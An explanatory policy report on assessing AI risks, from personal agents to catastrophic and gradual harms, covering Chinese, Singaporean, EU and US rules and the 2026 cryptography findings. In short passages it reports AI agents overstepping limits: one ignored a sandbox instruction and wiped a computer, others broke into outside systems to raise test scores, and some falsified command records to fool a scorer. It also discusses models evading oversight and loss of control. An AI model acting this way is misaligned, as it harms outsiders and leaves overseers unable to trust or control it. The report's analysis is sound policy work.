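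Simpler advice from IMDA would have helped more. In its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people control through chat apps, IMDA recommends keeping the agent off any main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. It also prefers technical limits to written instructions, which an agent may forget or someone may bypass. The student had apparently relied on an instruction to stay in the sandbox. If the agent had run on a separate machine with no access to the work computer, it could not have wiped that computer's data.

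### Guidance from China and Singapore

China has issued several documents on AI agents in 2026. On May 8, three government bodies released a policy on developing agents and setting standards for their use. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right.

In June, the state news site Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, among others, published a guide that sorts assistant agents into five security levels. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) reports that the guide calls for a person to review high-risk actions, including any that move money in financial services. Such a rule could have saved Nina's deposit. The levels measure how well an agent withstands attacks and records its actions, so a buyer can match an agent to the risk of the task. They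 are less useful for assessing an agent that resists every attack but emails a diagnosis to 60 people.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is broader. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it released the framework in September. The main text sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals the agent's login details, or it has more access than it needs.
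- **Reasoning and planning:** it misunderstands its task, or an attacker changes its goal.
- **Tools:** it uses a tool that an attacker has taken over, or one that returns false data.
- **Memory:** it keeps information it should not, or an attacker alters or steals what it has stored.

These groups follow the parts of an agent, which suits an engineer looking for faults. They can help an assessor work out how Nina's agent might leak the diagnosis, but they contain no entry for her father. Elsewhere, the framework does consider outsiders. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack other people's systems, and it describes models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It also grades risks by how and where people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely it is used. Grading by how widely a system is used could help with the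 restaurant tables, since 3,000 agents can do damage that one can't. A separate appendix contains a risk management framework for agents.

Singapore's framework does more for outsiders in practice. IMDA advises organizations to require human approval before an agent takes an irreversible step, such as sending a message or making a payment. The framework's list of possible harms includes leaked personal data, unfair hiring decisions and outside systems overwhelmed with requests. The last of these covers the booking website, which all four older methods missed.

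Neither framework is binding, so neither legally requires anyone to identify outsiders. Li (2026), in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, quotes the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng, who expects regulators to use China's framework as a benchmark anyway. A company that wants to stay on good terms with regulators may follow it closely.

Outsiders are also missing from the lists of people who share responsibility. TC260 assigns duties to developers, service providers and users. IMDA's diagram of the organizations and people involved in an agent extends only from model developers to end users. IMDA wants every agent to have a unique identity tied to someone accountable, so that it can identify itself to its organization, its user and other agents. The owner of the overloaded booking site is none of these, but would benefit more than most from knowing whose agent it was. IMDA also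 lets the organization using an agent decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, although outsiders may bear much of it.

An assessor could fill part of this gap by starting from the agent's permissions, which are easier to know in advance than its tasks. Access to an inbox affects everyone who has written to the account holder or appears in their messages. Permission to send email affects everyone in the address book, and a payment card affects merchants. For each group, the assessor can ask what the worst likely mistake would be and whether a limit would prevent it. Nina's agent could hide guests' addresses from one another by default, hold one reservation at a time, and wait a few seconds before reloading a page. Browser access is the hardest permission to assess because it can affect almost anyone online, so the developer would have to limit what the agent can do on any site instead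 of trying to list the owners of every site.

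## Catastrophic risks, where the affected party may be everyone

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, and each company or law sets its own threshold for it. An engineered epidemic could reach anyone, whereas a careless email from a personal AI agent harms people in one address book. Listing "everyone" as the affected party gives an assessor little to work with.

AI help with biological weapons is the main case here because companies have set thresholds for it and researchers have tested it with human participants in a real laboratory.

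### Verdicts on recent models

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it also treats that model as having reached CB-1.

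As a precaution, the company treats a model this way if it can't rule out that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, even if it hasn't shown that one could. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra.

The verdicts on CB-2 are riskier because they are negative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. If that is wrong, the model lacks safeguards it needs. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the conclusion depends mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found its strategic judgment, ideas and sense of its own accuracy too weak. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last added an automated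 test for CB-2 in May, three months earlier. Human testers can notice poor judgment that a multiple-choice test would miss, but they are slow and expensive, and a different group might reach a different verdict.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

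The same ability can reach very different groups of people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organizations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply.

Some people have already tried to misuse Claude for this purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported biological weapons development. WDBO adds that Anthropic's findings covered December 2025 to August 2026 and also included spyware and propaganda. These users were scientists, whereas the usual threat model for known weapons concerns a novice.

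### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work, which a model's score on a biology test doesn't measure. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' biology filters turned off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

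Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them instructions for the experiments or told them which materials to choose. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

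The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

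The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The one in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the one in the third met it. People with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The models explained a routine procedure well but were worse at the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. Heavier AI users did no better at the cell task than lighter users.

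### From the trial to the danger

These models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, yet they did not help more beginners finish. This is good evidence against treating a high score as proof that a novice could build a weapon, since the step from a test score to actual harm is large and uncertain.

The trial's result is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people finished, so if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

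Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the main analysis. They estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25, which even this more sensitive analysis could not rule out.

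The trial also differed from a real attack. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that could make an attack harder, and its DNA task was easier than the one an attacker would face. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better, or start with more training. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

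The trial's largest problem is that it tested older models. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the newest model it included came out in August 2025. Developers have since released models that are much better at long tasks, but the evidence for this improvement comes from written tests, a kind of evidence that predicted laboratory results poorly. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish will always describe older models. Companies could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready and repeating one or two of the tasks with each major model. Until someone does, it is reasonable to require safeguards for current models without claiming to know how much those models help.

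### Why ten quiet years prove little

Insurers judge the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but this does not work for rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Observers can reject a value of p with 95% confidence if it makes that chance less than 5%. For ten years, solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so a decade without a catastrophe rules out only annual probabilities above about 26%.

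| Years without a catastrophe | Annual probabilities ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above about 53% |
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

ChatGPT came out four years ago, and its record so far doesn't rule out an annual risk of catastrophe that nobody would accept from a power station. Even this calculation is generous because it assumes that the risk stays constant, while four years with weaker models provide little evidence about a fifth year with a stronger one. Past records can't help at all in estimating the risk of human extinction, since there would be no survivors to record it.

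A frequent harm with the same expected size is much easier to study. Compare two invented dangers:

- An AI-assisted epidemic has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10 million people, so it kills 10,000 a year on average.
- Bad medical advice from chatbots kills 10,000 people every year, one at a time.

The second danger causes about 833 deaths a month. Chance alone would usually move that number by less than 60. If a company halves the rate with a better model, the monthly count falls to about 417, and investigators can see the improvement almost at once. (They would still have to work out which deaths the advice caused, which is difficult.)

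If a company installs a safeguard that halves the annual risk of the epidemic, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic rises from 99.0% to 99.5%. Someone looking only at the record could not tell whether the safeguard worked, or even whether the company had installed it.

An assessor can learn more by splitting the path to a catastrophe into steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow this method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Where there is no history to count, they recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and writing down the assumptions behind each one. An invented version for biological weapons might look like this:

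| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt produces a working weapon | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that the weapon causes a catastrophe | 1% | 10% |
| Catastrophes per year | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. That gap reflects real uncertainty, but it makes the estimates of little use to a company whose risk limit falls between them. Hong and colleagues' trial is mostly relevant to the second row. If AI help multiplied that row by 2.35, the top of their range, the total would also be 2.35 times as high, whatever its starting value. So an assessor may be able to estimate by what factor a model raises a risk without knowing how large the risk was before. The assessor could use that factor to compare two versions of a model, but not to show that either is acceptable.

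Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is milder for harms that companies can reverse. Capability tests are weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic, but they are available before anyone dies.

### Severity without anyone to consult

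A human rights assessor would rank an engineered epidemic first for severity, even if its probability were low. Ranking by severity corrects a common failing in companies, where staff spend most of their time on problems customers complain about.

Ranking risks by severity gives little help in deciding which catastrophes to prioritize. Two scenarios that could each kill everyone are equally severe, even if one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and the other has a 1 in a trillion chance. To choose between them, the assessor needs the probabilities, which nobody can measure well.

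Consultation is even harder. In Myanmar, assessors could ask activists what they feared and learn how phone shops set up Facebook accounts, but there is no comparable group to consult about an epidemic that has not happened. Assessors could still learn something from people who would have to respond, such as nurses who know how quickly the local hospital runs out of beds. Staff at companies that sell DNA could also tell them which orders are hard to check.

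A catastrophe that affects everyone can still harm some people much more than others. Suppose an epidemic infects a million people in each of two countries. It kills 10,000 in the country where hospitals have enough oxygen and 30,000 in the country where they don't. A capability test of the model would give the same result for both countries. An assessor who starts with the affected parties would ask about oxygen supplies and who would get a vaccine last. The answers could change what a developer pays for, since a stock of protective equipment in the second country might save more lives than another filter on the model.

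Consultation is also a way to get consent, but when a risk affects everyone, consulting a sample or a representative can't provide it. A random sample of citizens could discuss the risk and vote on it, but the people who voted no, and those whom nobody asked, would still be exposed. Future people can't take part. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, whose job is to make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An AI developer could appoint someone similar to argue for the interests of people not yet born, but that person could not report future people's views or agree to a risk on their behalf.

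### Liability beyond a company's assets

In a catastrophe, even the richest developers could owe more than they own. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a system with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. Other people bear the remaining $800 million. If the catastrophe leaves no courts or claimants, the developer would pay nothing.

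Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, and pass an insurer's inspections. American nuclear operators have to buy private insurance, and if an accident at any operator's reactor exceeds that cover, they all have to contribute to a shared pool. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. But insurance cover is also capped, and an insurer that covers the first $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $50 billion or $1 trillion. Its inspections will help prevent the larger accident only to the extent that the same carelessness leads to both.

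Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose the developer above has such a near miss in 2% of years. Damages of $40 billion per near miss, which the developer could pay and survive, would cost it an average of $800 million a year (0.02 × $40 billion) and close the gap.

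For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the gap would be $9.8 billion a year, and the developer would have to pay $490 billion in damages for each near miss, more than twice what it is worth. So the remedy works for disasters that cost somewhat more than a company can pay, but not for the largest ones.

Courts would also have to estimate how close the near miss came to catastrophe, using the same poor evidence that assessors have. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. A victim who lost $10 million therefore could not collect anywhere near $40 billion in punitive damages. Some near misses leave no victim with a claim, as when a software maintainer refused a Claude agent's malicious code in July. A regulator that could fine companies for near misses would not need to wait for a victim to sue,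 but it would still have to find out about the near miss.

### The weaknesses in encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before any model found them. The companies had told the US government before the announcement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

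Nobody had reported any harm, and an assessor who started with a list of banks, hospitals and their customers would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the mathematics. The companies learned of it by testing what their models could do.

Planners who started with exposed systems also deserve some credit. They had worried for years that quantum computers would one day break much of today's encryption, so replacements already existed. These post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not have the newly found weaknesses. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the US government's most important systems to the new standards, a plan that the AI findings made more urgent.

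The response to the discovery depended on knowing whose systems were exposed. On December 2, the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's secret communications, told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency first instructed them to list every place where they use the affected type of encryption and to decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update. The operators have to compile that list themselves because a capability test can't produce it, and some of them don't know what equipment is in their own buildings.

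The harm an attack causes depends heavily on whether people use the system it breaks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the cipher AES. Both took considerable mathematical skill, but neither affected any system in use, so nobody had to replace anything.

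The human rights test of whether anyone can undo a harm is useful here too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A hospital that changes its encryption next spring will protect the records it sends from then on, but not those that somebody copied in 2024. That is a reason to change the encryption first on information that will still be sensitive in 20 years, such as psychiatric records or the names of informants, even if other systems carry more traffic.

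Some organizations will also take much longer than others to move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. A security executive quoted by Otto expects the most trouble at infrastructure operators and other organizations that are short of money and staff. The executive's company sells help with such changes, but the prediction is plausible. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that even federal agencies were behind. People who depend on infrastructure operators, such as a water company's customers, can't make the updates themselves.

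Warning these people is difficult when the affected party is nearly everyone online, including the attackers. The companies could not name the weak algorithms without telling criminals and hostile governments where to look. But a vague warning causes problems too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly conflicting messages in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. One US official had to explain that nobody was draining bank accounts, after the NSA and two other government bodies had already stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

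Most capability thresholds for cyberattacks describe a model breaking into systems, and a flaw in mathematics that many systems share fits that description poorly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had already called it odd that Anthropic's August report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company needed to address them anyway. The December findings strengthen his case, because one discovery could expose hospitals, banks and power grids at once.

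### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that some catastrophes may have no date on which the danger becomes obvious. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a far more intelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Each harm may be survivable, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes a collapse.

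If a cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity for a week, people will suffer, but order will hold if they trust the news and the government can pay for emergency supplies. The same attack could lead to a breakdown of order if fake reports have taught people to ignore official advice and the state is nearly bankrupt. An investigator who studied only the attack would blame it for the breakdown and miss the years of damage that came before.

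*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger that needs no final shock and no malicious AI. The paper argues that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence even where they can't vote. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each role, institutions can do without people, and people's influence shrinks. Competition pushes companies and countries to make this substitution, because one that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

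Taxes show how this could work. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, and AI takes over half of all paid work. If other wages stay the same, the government loses a quarter of its revenue (0.5 × 0.5). It may replace the money by taxing a few AI companies. Those companies then have more influence over the government than the workers who used to pay, and can use it to shape the rules for the next round of automation. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about such links, where losing economic influence leads to losing political influence, and vice versa.

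Earlier machines left plenty of work that only people could do, and a general AI system may not. When machines replaced most farm work, the farm workers' descendants found other jobs and kept their votes. Governments could tax AI profits and share them out, and voters who disliked the results could demand a change, but a government that no longer depended on their work would have less reason to listen. How much this matters is uncertain, because rulers have other reasons to respect elections, and people with time and money may become more politically active. The argument includes no reliable estimate of how likely voters are to lose influence in this way.

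### Could a threshold on one model detect this?

Suppose 40 AI systems each take over 1% of a country's paid work. Each developer tests its own system and truthfully reports that its effect on society is small. Together the systems have replaced 40% of paid work, though none of them exceeded a risk threshold on its own. Making each test more accurate would not help, because the harm comes from the total.

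Estimates of marginal risk, which count only what one company adds to the danger from everyone else, make this worse. In a gradual catastrophe, every company could correctly show that its marginal contribution was negligible. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August report for estimating both absolute and marginal risk.

A defender of thresholds can answer that gradual disempowerment requires very capable models, which a test could at least detect. A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research by replacing the company's researchers could probably do a lot of other office work too. It would be sensible to start watching for wider effects when a model crosses such a threshold, but the crossing can't show whether those effects are happening. One country might adopt the model slowly and share the profits, while another might dismiss half its civil service in a year.

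Methods that start with affected parties can also miss effects on society as a whole. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, each deployer assesses its own use of a system. A human rights assessment can consider the right to take part in public life, and the Council of Europe's method includes democracy, but assessors normally apply both to one company or project at a time. Even an employer that consults every worker it plans to replace will hear about lost wages but not about the national tax base. Of the schemes discussed so far, the systemic layer in Weidinger and colleagues' proposal comes closest to filling this gap, because it studies effects on society and the economy directly.

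Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence itself. Governments could track how much national income goes to wages, how much of their own revenue depends on wages, and how many important decisions AI systems make without anyone reviewing them. These figures would cover all AI systems at once, but they would be slow to change, and an aging population or a shift in trade could move them too. No single company would be responsible for a bad result, so a government would have to decide in advance what to do if the figures crossed a threshold.

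It would also need better data. Developers could report how many hours of work their agents perform, but a developer usually can't tell whether a customer used an agent to replace a clerk or to help one. Employers would have to report that.

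## Laws and proposals that combine capability tests with definitions of harm

Some laws and proposals require developers to test their most capable models and specify which harms the tests are meant to prevent. They combine the approach of company safety frameworks, which start with what a model can do, with that of Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which starts with the people a deployer may harm.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

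The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 3, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
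- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale from the developer to the companies that build on the model, and on to their customers.

The definition therefore requires a risk to meet both a capability condition and a harm condition. A weak, outdated model that gives thousands of patients bad advice may not meet the capability condition.

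Testing every model for such risks would take regulators too long, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect guide to risk, but a good first filter because developers can measure it easily and predict it early.

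The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, after considering the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model: its size, its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The other two concern exposure: the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and the number of registered end users.

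Registered users are easy to count, but they are only some of the people at risk. If 10,000 letting agencies each use a model to screen 50 applicants, a criterion based on registered users counts the 10,000 agencies but none of the 500,000 applicants.

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- Evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
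- Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the Commission's AI Office.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

A single death can be a serious incident, so developers may have to report harms far too small to count as systemic.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. A developer that follows it goes through these steps:

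1. List the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include risks to mental health, privacy and democratic processes, and from non-consensual intimate images.
2. Write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.
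3. Collect evidence from tests, past incidents, experts and other sources.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria set in advance.
6. Add safeguards, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, and keep watching for problems afterward.

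Capabilities enter at the third step, along with propensities and the conditions of use. The propensities listed in the chapter include inventing facts, discriminating, ignoring the law, resisting changes to the model's goals, and colluding with other AI systems. The conditions of use include the model's tools, the number of users, the amount of human oversight and the vulnerability of particular groups. An assessor following the chapter closely would therefore have to distinguish an agent that drafts email from one that sends it, even if both run on the same model.

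The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers based on capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any its models have reached. The developer must also explain why the risk at each tier would be acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests were wrong or its safeguards weaken.

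The chapter sets no maximum probability or number of deaths. One developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic and another only 1 in a million, and both could claim to follow the Code if they gave reasons. The AI Office could challenge the first developer only by arguing that its reasons were inadequate.

A developer also has much more freedom over risks outside the compulsory four. If it concludes that emotional dependence on its chatbot is not a systemic risk, it doesn't have to define any tiers for that risk. But under the Code it should at least consider mental health, which no capability threshold covered when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

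The chapter also partly covers the period before release, when developers should run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when a model gets new tools or more staff get access to it. The full report is due only when a model goes on the market. A lighter test before OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 could have led the company to consider what its agents might reach.

### Signatories and enforcement

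Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, which is large enough to influence developers if the AI Office has staff who can find flaws in long technical arguments.

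### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American laws do set numbers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

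- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature amended the act in 2026 to follow California's definition.

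| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
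| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore chooses the capability threshold for a harm that the state has defined.

Plenty of serious harm falls below the line, as three invented cases show.

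| Harm | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in a year | Not covered, because the deaths are separate incidents | Could count as a risk to public mental health |
| A hospital's AI gives doctors the wrong doses, and 55 patients die in one night | Probably not covered, because the AI did none of the three things listed | Could count as a risk to public health if many hospitals use the model |
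| An agent cheats two million people out of $400 each | Not covered, because the total is $800 million | Could count as harmful manipulation |

The last column uses "could" because the developer decides whether each risk is systemic. A fixed numerical threshold is easier to enforce, but the law does not protect people from harms that fall below it. The thresholds also don't distinguish among harms above them, so they don't help a company decide whether to work first on a risk to 60 people or one to 60 million.

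California might have been entitled to a report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, even though it killed nobody and there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their commands, but it is debatable whether that meets the definition, since they seem to have been trying to fool the scorer.

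SB 53 addresses companies' internal use of their own models better than most laws do. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and normally to send the state a summary every three months.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify" set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and public bodies check that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather the evidence that later laws will need. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports to deal with first.

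The question of which models a law covers has become more urgent since SB 53 passed. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that this excluded DeepSeek's then-latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. It also warned that more efficient training could put very capable models below the threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that this has happened. It reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

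California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating. It could recommend adding a capability test, or criteria for reach like the EU's, since a model with 100 million users deserves attention even if it was cheap to train.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call SB 53 a critical first step. Illinois has already gone further on verification. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

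Better information alone would not allow California to stop a dangerous model. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law would also need emergency powers for when the government learns that a catastrophe is under way or imminent.

### A limit on when the government may act

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to determine what a company has to assess and disclose, whereas the draft uses them to limit what the government can do. Officials who expected a model to kill 40 people could not use this power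 to stop its release.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Without a high threshold for blocking a model, officials could use small or speculative harms as an excuse to punish a company they disliked, but lawmakers could guard against that with a right of appeal instead.

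*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would replace the single threshold with a scale of hazard levels. Government agencies and national laboratories would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires, as the US already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Unlike a single threshold, a scale can require moderate safeguards for moderate dangers. But the levels would cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would still leave out the suicides and the wrong doses.

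### Liability for harm to third parties

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

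A rule about unintended actions fits the July break-in at Hugging Face much better than product liability or laws against hacking do. How much it would help depends on details such as whether a victim can recover purely financial losses, and whether a model acts "unintentionally" when its developer deliberately switched off the safeguards.

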